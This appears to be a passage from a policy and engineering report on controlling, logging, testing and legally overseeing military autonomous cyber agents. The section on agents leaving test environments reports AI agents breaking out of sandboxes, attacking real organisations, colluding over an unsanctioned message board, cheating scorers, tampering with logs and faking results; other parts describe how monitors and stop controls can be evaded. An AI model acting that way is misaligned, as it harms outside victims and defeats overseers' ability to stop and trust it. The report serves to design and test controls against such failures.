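"Minimal human oversight" could mean that no one would watch the agent. In the documents, operators can at least set initial triggers for what and where to attack, which is a basic form of authorised limits. The published accounts don't include a cap on copies, an expiry time or a stop command, although the Army may have specified these elsewhere.

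Discovery can end a secret operation, expose the same tools on other networks and provoke retaliation, and a log left on the adversary's machine would list everything the agent had done there. These risks justify hiding the record from the adversary, but the Army can still keep a copy on its own systems, where its inspectors can read it without alerting anybody.

An agent's route matters as much as its target, because the agent can damage systems along the way. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, asked whether an agent might pass through an American water utility where an adversary has set up its command system, and take down the utility too. The utility's engineers would see only an unexplained failure. The agent should therefore report every machine it entered and every change it made. A list of 40 machines and 200 changes, at 100 bytes per entry, would take up only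 24 kilobytes, but an agent that has to stay almost silent may still be unable to send it safely.

Copies of the agent for different devices, such as the iPad on the slide, are different programs, so approving the laptop version gives little assurance about the others. If the agent assembled a new version during the mission, it would be running software that nobody had tested or reviewed. Where a commander allows self-copying at all, the specification should restrict it to versions that testers have examined and whose hashes appear in the authorised limits.

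### Keeping the record outside the agent

The simplest remedy is to record the commander's decision before launch. The commander signs the limits, the software hashes and the estimate of civilian harm, and deposits them with an office outside the operating unit. This adds no traffic on the adversary's network and prevents anyone from widening the limits afterwards to fit what the agent did. If that office should not yet see the plan, the commander can add a random number to the file, so that nobody can guess its contents from the hash, and deposit only the hash. Reviewers who later receive the file can check it against the hash. However, a record made before launch can't show what the agent did afterwards.

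When the agent's planner runs on the operator's own server, logging at the operator's end fills much of that gap. Every command then passes through the operator's switch, which can record it without the agent's help. The defensive agent can work this way throughout. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that on 30 November CISA advised organisations to gather their security and operational logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform. For the defensive agent, this platform should accept new entries from the switch but not let the agent change old ones. Otherwise, an intruder who took over the agent could also alter the record of what it had done.

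An offensive agent that works alone leaves much less of a record at the operator's end, perhaps only the launch and a few contacts. The agent can keep its own encrypted log and send it at the next contact. If it encrypts each entry with the operator's public key, an adversary who captures the agent cannot read the earlier entries, because only the operator holds the secret key. However, an adversary who is already watching the machine can read each entry before the agent encrypts it.

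Delay also leads to lost records. If an agent makes contact every six hours and fails at a random moment, three hours of records are lost on average, or up to 12 hours if the previous contact also failed. Self-deletion creates a similar gap because the agent has to send its last report before it deletes itself, so it can report only that deletion is about to begin. If the 72-hour mission ends with six hours of clean-up and no further contact, the record should mark those hours as "unknown" rather than show the plan as completed.

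A hash chain protects whatever log the operator does receive. It takes three steps:

1. A program calculates the hash of the first entry.
2. For each later entry, it joins the previous hash to the new entry and calculates the hash of the two together.
3. It deposits the latest hash with someone who can't edit the log. A reviewer later recalculates the chain and checks that the result matches.

In symbols, if eᵢ is entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", then:

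h₁ = H(e₁), and hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

If someone edits entry 40 in a log of 500, changing "headquarters server" to "office workstation", hash 40 changes and so does every hash after it. The last hash then no longer matches the deposited copy. The same happens if someone removes an entry from the middle.

Anyone who controls the log can rewrite the entries made since the last deposit. If the defensive agent logs 120 isolations an hour and deposits a hash once an hour, up to 120 entries can be rewritten. Depositing a hash every minute reduces that to about two. The offensive agent can include its latest hash in each six-hourly report, which adds only 32 bytes with a common hash function. An adversary who later captures the agent can't alter entries made before the last report without the operator noticing.

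A chain can't reveal an event that the agent never logged, and it can't show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it. If an agent mistakes a clinic for a supply office, its log will record an attack on a supply office and the chain will still be intact. To find missing events, reviewers need a second source. If the firewalls counted 2,880 isolations in a day and the agent's log holds 2,876, reviewers need to explain the difference of four. On the adversary's network, the only second source may be intelligence or the victim's account, so an intact chain from the offensive agent deserves less trust than one from the defensive agent.

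### Inspectors and courts

Inspectors can usually see more than anyone else outside the unit because they work inside the classified system. They should be able to obtain the record without asking the unit under investigation. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026) reports that a House committee's bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general more authority to investigate fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement. An Army operation would normally fall to the Army's or the Pentagon's inspector general instead, so the record must identify which command was in charge and under what legal authority it acted.

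Courts need different evidence to hold a state responsible than to convict a commander. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, point out that the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, even if software carried out the act. An individual commander's criminal liability is harder to establish. In the Blaškić case, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that commanders must have had information that put them on notice of offences, and that knowing of some slight risk was not enough. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court also covers military commanders who "should have known".

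A record of what the commander's display showed, and when, could help to convict or clear a commander. Under the Blaškić test, a commander whose agents report almost nothing is harder to hold responsible, because the commander receives no warnings. A specification can reduce this advantage by setting minimum content for reports and requiring the commander to sign for any exception, which would put the decision to stay uninformed on record.

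### What the United States must tell Congress

The main rules are in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. Section 395 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". The term covers offensive and defensive operations intended to affect a terrorist organisation or a country, outside publicly acknowledged hostilities. The operation must also meet at least one further test, such as a medium or high estimate of collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection, unless the Secretary decides to include it anyway.

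Section 396 has no exception for acknowledged wars. Under this section, the U.S. Code requires that the committees receive notice within 48 hours after the military uses as a weapon any cyber capability that a military department has approved for that use under international law. The committees must also receive a quarterly summary of the legal reviews of cyber weapons. Both sections exempt training exercises to which every affected nation has consented and covert action, which is reported separately through the intelligence committees.

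Officials' estimates trigger notification under section 395, so the pre-launch record should preserve them. An agent like the one in the ECHOTRIBBLE documents would aim for a low chance of detection, which removes one of the triggers. If it deleted itself without reporting, officials might also never learn of collateral effects that should have triggered notice.

The rule may also not cover preparation. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argued that section 395 would not change the oversight of some cyber operations that prepare for conventional ones. Congress has since rewritten the definition, but the definition still requires an intended "cyber effect", so an agent that enters a network and only waits might not qualify.

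An October 2026 proposal by Malik and colleagues would start the reporting period earlier, when the government authorises a deployment. It covers systems that can start offensive cyber operations without real-time human approval and might affect civilian infrastructure. The government would have 72 hours to tell a legislative oversight body the target scope and foreseeable collateral effects, and to confirm that officials had assessed proportionality. The body could question the technical reviewers in closed session and would publish a redacted summary.

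Suppose the commander authorises and launches the offensive agent at hour 0, the agent first disables a server at hour 10, and the operation ends at hour 72.

| Rule | Clock starts | Latest time for notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 395 | End of the operation | Hour 120 |
| Section 396 | Use as a weapon | Hour 58 |
| Malik and colleagues' proposal | Authorisation | Hour 72 |

The section 396 figure is based on reading "use" as the first attack. If "use" means the whole deployment, notice could also be delayed until hour 120. If the agent has stopped reporting, nobody knows when the operation ended, so the record should count the section 395 notice period from the scheduled expiry.

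The deadline Malik and colleagues propose wouldn't guarantee that a legislature reviews an autonomous cyber weapon before it acts, though they object that none has ever done so. In this example the notice could arrive just as the mission ended. They also overstate the gap in American law. They contrast 48-hour notice of certain physical operations with quarterly briefings on cyber operations, but overlook sections 395 and 396, which require notice of individual cyber operations. Their proposal would still add something in the United States, because the deadline starts at authorisation and so doesn't depend on anyone knowing what the agent did.

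It would have a larger effect in other countries. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for covert action. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine a particular operation only if it and the Prime Minister agree that the operation is no longer under way. Australian law bars the equivalent committee from reviewing particular operations, past, current or proposed. Germany's oversight panel covers the intelligence services but not the military's cyber forces.

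As a check, Malik and colleagues used a language model to code the same laws three times. Only the American committees qualified in all three runs, as in the human coding, although the runs matched that coding exactly in just 53 per cent of cases. The British and Australian findings are more secure because they rest on explicit wording in the statutes. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their French and German readings against a military cyber deployment.

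As a compromise, Canada lets a minister block the review of an ongoing operation if the review would be harmful. The minister must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would also require the authorisation record to be handed over at the start, so that someone outside the executive holds it even while the review is delayed.

A government could still avoid the duty by never making the internal finding that triggers it. Malik and colleagues would therefore attach the duty to the authorisation itself. A technical standard can support this with a launch procedure that blocks the offensive agent from starting until an office outside the operating unit confirms that it holds the signed limits, the software hashes and the estimate of civilian harm. That office would need to be staffed around the clock to avoid delaying urgent missions, but the deadline for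 notice would then run from a dated record that the unit could not skip or backdate.

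## Testing whether the controls work, and scoring the result

Successful missions may never test an agent's controls, because a controller has no reason to stop an agent that is behaving well. If 300 trials show only that the defensive agent contains intrusions, they provide no evidence about the stop, the handover between controllers or the monitor's cap on isolations. A specification should therefore require separate trials of each control, in which testers plant a fault and measure whether people or the monitor can correct it.

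### From single controls to whole missions

ISO/IEC TS 8200 divides controllability checks into verification, validation and retrospective validation. In ordinary engineering usage, verification compares a product with its specification, and validation compares it with what its users need. Retrospective validation comes after a period of real use and relies on operating records.

| Stage | What testers check on the defensive agent |
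| --- | --- |
| Verification, functional tests | Each control has the specified effect, whatever state the agent is in |
| Verification, non-functional tests | The control works fast enough, under full load and with a server out of service |
| Validation | Real operators on a realistic mission notice a fault and correct it in time |
| Retrospective validation | The stops, refusals and corrections of the past months worked as the trials predicted |

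Functional tests should cover every pairing of state and command. The defensive agent has five states ("watching", "isolating", "paused", "stopped" and "unknown") and five commands (take control, release control, pause, resume and stop), which makes 25 pairings. The agent should refuse some of these, such as "resume" from someone who has already released control, and testers need to try those too.

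ISO/IEC lists three ways a system can enter a state: an outside command, an automatic change when a condition is met, and an outside event that forces the change. Testers should therefore put the agent into the "stopped" state in all three ways, by ordering it to stop, letting its authority lapse, and cutting power to its host computer.

ISO/IEC also distinguishes a sufficient condition, which brings about a change of state by itself, from a necessary one, which has to hold but is not enough. A stop order should be sufficient. Testers can check this by switching off each other component in turn, including the log server, the display and the time server, and ordering a stop each time. If the stop fails when the log server is down, the design has a dependency that ordinary tests would miss.

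A test should continue after the display shows the new state. If the recovery function reconnects 60 machines and they all request updates at once, they may overload a working server. Under TS 8200, control is effective only if its side effects are acceptable, the controller uses the correct span of control, and the control works as intended. A stop that halts the agent but also disables the firewalls would not count as effective control.

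### Trials on a cyber range

Validation needs a cyber range, which is a simulated network for exercises and tests. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, compiled 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems for the US Navy's research office. A drafter can turn each question into a requirement. Several of them concern testing:

- Did testers push the system to its breaking point, so that operators know where that point is?
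- Did a red team (testers who play the enemy) try specifically to provoke inappropriate behaviour?
- Did the trials use a fully representative sample of operators?
- Did an independent party from outside the Department of Defense witness them?

For the controls of a cyber agent, three conditions matter most.

| Condition | How testers create it | What counts as a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Degraded link | Drop messages at random, then cut the link halfway through an action | The agent acts after its authority has lapsed, or the display shows old data as current |
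| False data | Plant alerts in one sensor and old entries in the network map | The agent isolates a protected machine, or the monitor fails to block the order |
| Tired operator | Hold the trial in the last two hours of a real night shift | The controller takes longer to intervene than the specification assumes |

The trials with tired operators mainly test the designers' assumptions about how quickly controllers respond. The estimate that the defensive agent's network would lose 500 machines in a malfunction assumed that a controller orders a stop within 90 seconds. If controllers at the end of a night shift take four minutes, the loss rises to 1,250 machines. The remedy is an earlier automatic pause, since orders can't prevent fatigue.

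These conditions also occur together, because an intruder who plants false data may cut the link as well. Three kinds of link, three kinds of data and two kinds of operator make 18 combinations. Running 300 trials of each, at 20 minutes a trial, would take operators 1,800 hours on the range. Automating the trials that need no operator, and running 59 trials of each combination with people, would reduce this to 354 hours. However, 59 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, and the test report should state this limit.

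### What a clean run of trials proves

The 299 clean trials of the ten-second stop are one case of a general rule. After n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is consistent with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 trials, p is about 1 per cent, or 100 failures in 10,000 actions. At 120 proposals an hour, the defensive agent reaches 10,000 in three and a half days.

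A supplier whose control fails once in 300 trials cannot fix the fault and keep the other 299 results, because the fix creates a new version that those trials did not test. If the supplier leaves the version unchanged and accepts the failure, supporting the same 1 per cent claim takes 473 trials in total, with no second failure.

The specification should also set the number of trials in advance and require the supplier to report all of them. A control that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials in a series. A supplier who runs the series 14 times without telling the buyer has a better-than-even chance of getting at least one series with no failures to present.

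All these figures assume that the trials are independent, and trials of software often are not. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios, each run 10 times. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is ρ, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly:

300 ÷ (1 + 9ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. The agents that reached real systems during tests in 2026 failed in clusters like this. Anthropic's July review identified six runs in which a model broke into an outside organisation, and in four of them the model attacked the real organisation that shared the fictional target's name. BTW Media warned against dividing the three incidents Anthropic reported by the 141,006 runs Anthropic had reviewed, since those runs differed in model, configuration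 and date.

Random trials are even weaker evidence when there is an adversary, because they estimate how often a control fails by chance, while an adversary looks for a condition that makes it fail every time. If a particular malformed message blocks the stop, random trials may never include it, but an adversary who finds it can send it every time. Red-team results are therefore better reported as the effort spent than as a failure rate. A report might state, for example, that four people with full access to the design spent three weeks trying to block the stop and could not.

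The network also changes after the trials end. Suppose that, a month later, 2 per cent of the agent's actions involve equipment or software that the trials did not cover. Nothing is known about the failure rate there, so in the worst case every such action fails, and the overall rate could be:

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 3%

Changes to the agent's configuration can matter even more. After its models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during such exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the commercial product's instructions and surrounding software. Trials should therefore use the exact configuration the unit will field.

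### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox, and their main victim was Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI missed several chances to stop them. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led investigators to the test, but OpenAI's technical report says on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

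*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs. Testers cannot treat agents that share information as independent trials, or rely on a score that the agent can alter.

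The other incidents had different causes. *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*, by Whiteman, Gold and Saltman, reports that in June an OpenAI agent researching health spending got into non-public files in an Australian government statistics system. The agent was running in an internal evaluation in which models looked up facts about Australia. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September through a public mailbox, which delayed word to the minister by five days. Reuters' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* adds that investigators do not believe the agent reached personal information, and that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of agents accessing outside systems.

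The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed its models' intrusions. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Gregory Allen, a former official at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as saying that nobody knows how widespread autonomous AI hacking is.

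In the 10 runs that went wrong at AISI, staff recorded 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by one model. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but that alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

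A military range will hold more dangerous agents than these, and its rules should address what went wrong. The range should block all outside connections by default. Before each series of trials, a separate team should try to reach the internet from inside, since neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew that their connection was open. Staff should also check that no fictional target shares a name or address with a real one. Each run needs its own sandbox with no shared storage, and no agent should be able to write to the scoring program or logs.

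Every task should have a permitted way to finish, even if that is only to report that the task is impossible. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. At AISI, a misconfigured prompt led some agents to wrongly conclude that no solution existed within the rules. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, so fixing the tasks won't prevent all misbehaviour.

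Impossible tasks are still useful if testers include them deliberately. Anthropic's pre-release testing did not reveal the behaviour, partly because it never included an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether it was real. To test the offensive agent, testers could remove the named target from the range and leave a similar machine just outside the authorised limits. The agent passes if it stops and reports that it cannot find the target.

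Such trials may not predict behaviour on a real network. When Anthropic recreated one incident as a simulation, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. It is hard to know whether they would have held back on a real network. The safer rule is to count every attempt to leave the authorised limits as a failure, whatever reason the agent gives, because an agent in the field may mistake a real network for an exercise.

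Someone must also have the authority to stop a trial and must use it early. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes is too long for a military range or a fielded system, because an agent that isolates 5 machines a second could isolate 9,000 in that time. The monitor should pause the agent at once, and staff can investigate afterwards.

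### Sahoo's Control Quality Score

After the trials, a buyer has dozens of results and may want a single number. Two proposals from 2026 combine the results into one, but in opposite ways. Sahoo's Control Quality Score measures control during a mission and is based on six ways people can lose control of an AI agent.

| Failure | What happens | Measure | Alert below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretive divergence | The agent takes an order to mean something the operator did not intend | n₁ = 1 − average difference between intended and actual meaning | 0.7 |
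| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but replans so that little changes | n₂ = (actual change ÷ intended change) ÷ target | 0.6 |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's assessment | n₃ = 1 − (largest gap in confidence ÷ maximum gap) | 0.6 |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small permitted actions add up to something nobody can undo | n₄ = 1 − (irreversibility budget used ÷ total budget) | 0.3 |
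| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | n₅ = 1 − (time since last update ÷ maximum time) | 0.5 |
| Cascade severance | Agents in a group treat one another as suspect, and the group stops responding to control | n₆ = share of agents that respond and behave consistently | 0.7 |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the score is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

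The mission continues normally while the score is above 0.8. From 0.6 to 0.8, operators check the agents more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions and their irreversibility budgets are frozen. Between 0.2 and 0.4, a person must approve each action, and below 0.2 the agents go to a predefined safe state. Software outside the agent enforces these restrictions, so the agent's reasoning can't override them.

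Sahoo illustrates the score with the eight drones from the irreversibility budget example, which are watching a river crossing. An adversary feeds them false sensor data, leading three of them to believe a valuable target is nearby. The commander tells them to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs.

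| Minute | Event | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Mission starts | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 23 | False data arrives | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 28 | One drone absorbs the correction | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 33 | Commander resets its beliefs | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 45 | Drones confirm their status | not given | not given | not given | 0.86 |

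The last row contradicts Sahoo's formulas. The budget used is a running total, so n₄ cannot rise unless a commander replenishes the budget, and the scenario mentions no such decision. The score cannot exceed n₄, which was 0.71 in minute 33, so it could not have reached 0.86 in minute 45. The drones should have stayed under closer monitoring instead of returning to normal operations.

The target used to calculate the correction measure also changes partway through. In minute 28, the drone made 40 per cent of the intended change and n₂ was 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. In minute 33, it made 88 per cent and n₂ was 0.88, which implies a target of 1. With a target of 1 throughout, the score in minute 28 would have been 0.40, at the boundary of the next level of restriction.

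Applying the formulas to the two cyber agents creates further problems. Once an agent has used more than 40 per cent of its budget, n₄ falls below 0.6 and the agent may take only reversible actions. A commander who sets a budget of 5 therefore gets about 2 in practice. For the offensive agent, which makes contact every six hours, n₅ stays above 0.8 between contacts only if the maximum time is more than 30 hours. The agent could then be silent for a day before it had to go to a safe state.

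Taking the lowest measure is valuable because a good log can't compensate for a broken stop. But it also makes the score sensitive to errors. If each of the six measures independently reads too low 1 per cent of the time, the score is too low about 6 per cent of the time. An adversary can restrict the agents by disturbing just one measure, an attack Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". Sahoo suggests varying the thresholds at random within approved ranges and keeping them secret. That makes the attack harder to aim, but also makes the agents' behaviour harder for their own operators to predict.

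### A weighted score with a legal threshold

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, score a system from public reports of how a state used it. Their measure of meaningful human control (MHC) has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1:

MHC = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

U is how well the state understands the system, P is how well it can predict the targets, O is whether it can override the system, T is how much time people have to intervene, and A is whether outsiders can audit the records. O is 0 if nobody can abort the operation, 0.5 if aborting requires a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a named operator can abort at any time.

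The score has to reach a threshold that Nayak and colleagues derive from two rules of humanitarian law. R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, and π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian:

MHC* = 0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/R)

With R = 15, the threshold is 0.875 for π = 0.85 and 0.98 for a wholly civilian target. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven real operations and an imaginary defensive system with a published weapons review and a real-time kill switch. The table shows five of the real operations and the imaginary system.

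| Case | U | P | O | T | A | MHC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volt Typhoon (Chinese access to US infrastructure) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Stuxnet | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| NotPetya | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| WannaCry | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Industroyer2 (malware aimed at Ukraine's power grid) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
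| Imaginary defensive system | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

All eleven real operations fall well short, and modest changes to the scores would not alter that. But Nayak and colleagues gave the lowest mark wherever public reports gave no information. They say this works against their finding that every operation fails, but it makes failure more likely. Much about secret operations goes unreported, so some of the low scores may reflect what outsiders don't know.

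The imaginary system passes narrowly and would fail if each of its scores dropped by a little over 0.035. When Nayak and colleagues had three instances of a language model apply the same scoring rules, all three scored it between 0.80 and 0.82, below the threshold. Their scores were close on all twelve cases, but copies of one model tend to make the same errors. Nayak and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether any deployable system would pass.

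A weighted sum also lets a strength hide a weakness. A system that scores 0.60 on override and 1.0 on everything else gets:

0.70 × 1.0 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88

That clears the threshold of 0.875, although with an override score of 0.60, people may be unable to stop the system when they need to. Under a minimum rule like Sahoo's, the same system would score 0.60. Nayak and colleagues point out this example and require a separate check on each part, with a pass mark of 0.93 for override. Their check is essential because the total can be even more misleading for other targets. If π is 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.63, and a system with no means of aborting could pass with a total of 0.70.

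The legal reasoning behind the threshold is weaker than the arithmetic. If a target has an 85 per cent chance of being civilian, the agent should not attack it, however good its controls are. Nothing in Additional Protocol I links that probability to the quality of an audit log. Nayak and colleagues state that their weights and thresholds are illustrative and that no court has adopted R = 15. They describe a panel of 8 to 15 experts that could set the weights, but have not convened it.

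Until somebody sets those weights and calibrates Sahoo's measures, a standard should not use either score to accept or reject a system. It can instead set a pass mark for each control, in units a commander understands, and require the system to meet them all. For the defensive agent, the stop might have to work in 300 trials at full load without a failure, and tired controllers might have to catch at least 80 per cent of planted errors. A score can still be useful on the controller's display, where a sudden fall would be a reason to check the separate measures behind it.

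## Putting the standard into contracts, fielding and updates

A pass mark in a voluntary standard binds nobody until someone with money or authority adopts it. For a military cyber agent, that usually happens in one of four ways:

| Route | Who enforces it | If the agent fails | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract clause | The buyer | The supplier must fix the fault or pay | It covers only what the clause names |
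| Acceptance test | Government testers | The buyer refuses delivery or withholds payment | It covers only the version delivered |
| Approval to operate | The official responsible for the network | The agent may not run there | The official can accept the risk and sign anyway |
| Alliance agreement | Each member government | Allies may refuse to work with the agent | Members may adopt only part of it |

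A promise to "conform to" a standard lets the supplier choose among its options, so the clause should name the requirement, the edition and the test:

> The delivered version of the agent shall meet the stop requirement in section 4 of the standard's second edition in all 300 trials of the government's acceptance test. The government shall pay the last 30 per cent of the price only after the agent passes.

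Once the government has paid, this clause gives it no leverage over later versions, but it still has leverage through the approval to operate, which the official can withdraw. The approval should list every control that failed its trials, so that whoever signs it knows what risk they are accepting.

### Who should publish the standard

| | US military standard | NATO agreement | IEEE or ISO standard |
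| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must agree | One department | Member nations, which then decide how far to apply it | Engineers and companies at IEEE, national standards bodies at ISO |
| Speed | Potentially quick, but MIL-STD-882E waited 11 years for its first change | Slow; the current drone-control agreement dates from 2017 | IEEE 7009 took seven years from project to publication |
| Openness | Usually free to read, but outsiders have little say | Varies, and governments do the drafting | Outsiders can take part, but ISO charges for most texts |
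| Classified detail | Possible | Possible, if every member may see it | None |

A US military standard is probably the best place to start, because one department can issue it and correct any mistakes in it. The standard should reuse ISO's terms and IEEE's design methods where they fit, and the department can then offer the same text to NATO.

The standard could have a public core and a classified annex. The core would contain the definitions, required functions and test methods, and the annex would contain the values that would help an enemy. For example, the core could require the defensive agent's authority to lapse after a set time without renewal, and the annex could set that time at 15 minutes. An intruder who knew the figure would know how long to block the link to make the authority lapse.

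Secrecy can also hide a weak requirement. If the secret annex allowed the agent a day to stop, the public text would look just as strict. The core should therefore state an outer limit for each secret value, such as 60 seconds for the stop, and the annex should only be able to tighten it. Suppliers without security clearances could then design most of the product from the core.

In February 2023 NATO's review board began drafting a certification standard for responsible AI, to help companies and institutions check projects against international law and the alliance's values. Such a certificate might save allies from repeating one another's paperwork, but a buyer would still need the trials, because a general certificate can't show how fast a particular agent stops.

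### The missing Oversight Plan

The Pentagon's preferred way to buy software is the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules for developing software in frequent small releases. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, June 2026) examines whether the pathway and related guidance give a programme office enough direction to buy AI. It follows two invented programmes through the planning phase. One combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets, and the other is conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. The paper rates the guidance on five concerns as "Explicit", "Partial" or "Absent".

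For the targeting system, the guidance was rated "Explicit" only on testing. It was rated "Partial" on data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight. The same guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps come from the demands of AI and not just from loose rules.

The Pentagon has plenty of principles on human oversight, but the pathway doesn't require an Oversight Plan or a review to check for one. A programme could therefore start development without showing that anyone will be able to override the system. The guidance also sets no triggers for retraining or reapproving a model, so an office might treat a major model change as a routine update.

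The author with experience of defence acquisition did all the coding, so the ratings are one person's judgements. The documents date from November 2025 or earlier. The study also can't show what offices actually do, since some may write good oversight plans without being told to. But the Government Accountability Office's small survey of AI projects is consistent with the study's findings.

A cyber standard can supply the missing document by requiring a plan that contains the approval table, authorised limits, stop deadlines, staffing and rules for retesting. It could also require the official who approves the programme to sign the plan before development starts.

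### The September 2026 software instruction

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), fills part of the gap. It took effect on 8 September and covers national security systems and secret special access programmes. It covers software funded from the department's research and prototyping budgets only once that software moves into acquisition or operational use. The ECHOTRIBBLE tool may therefore fall outside it for now, depending on which budget funds it.

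The instruction requires the armed services and defence agencies to define measurable performance benchmarks for each AI capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously afterwards. It lets them choose the benchmarks and doesn't mention stopping an agent. A programme office can use this clause without waiting for a new standard. If it makes "stops within 10 seconds" a benchmark, an agent that takes longer isn't ready to deploy.

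A person must also review and approve any change that AI makes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. In the defensive agent, these would include the monitor, the switch and the stop. Because Anthropic's testers refused so few dangerous commands, a standard should require rerunning the relevant tests as well as getting a person's approval.

Software teams must record the AI models and versions they use to generate or test software. A drafter should extend this requirement to the model that runs inside the agent. Services and agencies can request exceptions through an online portal, but the instruction itself lists no grounds for granting or refusing them. Any exception that affects a control should therefore have an expiry date and a named signatory.

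### What should trigger a retest

The Department of War tells software teams to treat testing as continuous and not as a final gate. For an agent's controls, a standard needs both: automated tests after every change, and a gate before a new version gets authority to act. Directive 3000.09 reopens its senior review when a weapon changes "substantially", which a cyber standard should replace with a list:

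| Change | What could go wrong | Minimum retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model, settings or standing instructions | The agent acts faster, or its mistakes become harder for reviewers to spot | Replay of past cases, monitor trials and reviewer trials |
| Tool or permission | The agent gains an action that nobody has rated | Rating of the action, then trials of each control against it |
| Network | The stop route or the list of protected machines is wrong | Stop, link-loss and recovery trials on a replica of the new network |
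| Mission | The old limits no longer match what the commander will accept | New limits, trials of those limits and, where the law requires it, legal review |
| Monitor, switch or stop route | Earlier trials no longer apply | All control trials from the beginning |

The system can enforce part of this list itself. If the hash of the model or any other listed part doesn't match the approved hash, the switch should block the agent's orders. Hashes can't detect a change in the network around the agent, so the specification also needs a limit on unfamiliar equipment. It might require a retest once 1 per cent of the agent's actions involve machines or software that the trials didn't cover.

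The instruction also tells officials to accept one another's security evidence instead of repeating assessments. That is sensible for checks on where the software came from and whether anyone has tampered with it, but not for stop trials, because their results depend on the network.

### A model update, step by step

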